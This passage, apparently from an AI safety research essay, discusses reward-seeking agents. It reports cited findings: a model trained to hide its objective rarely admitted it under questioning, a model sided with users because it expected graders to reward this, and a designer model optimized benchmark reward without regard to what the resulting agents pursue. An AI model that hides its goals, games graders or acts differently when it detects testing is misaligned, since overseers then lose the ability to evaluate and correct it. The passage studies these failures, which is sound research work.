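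Foresight only helps if the designer can tell the two agents apart. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a competent reward-seeker may score just as well in training as a model with the intended aims, and adding more tasks won't expose it if it keeps predicting the grader correctly. Asking the model may not work either. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to hide its objective, and an automated questioner then almost never got it to admit to having one, even when the questioner knew what to look for. Models can also recognize the tests. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model decides to side with users because it thinks that is what graders will reward.

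Reasoning can also make reward-seeking more likely. A blind search can find an agent that works for the grader only by chance, whereas a designer who wants a high benchmark score, and knows that attention to the grader raises it, could build one deliberately. GPT-5.2's instructions in the algorithm search were to increase reward, and its score measured only reward, so it had no reason to consider what the resulting agents would pursue. It would be informative to give a language model two designs like the agents above, tell it how often the grader will be wrong in use, and see whether it gives up the two points when its own score depends only on training performance.
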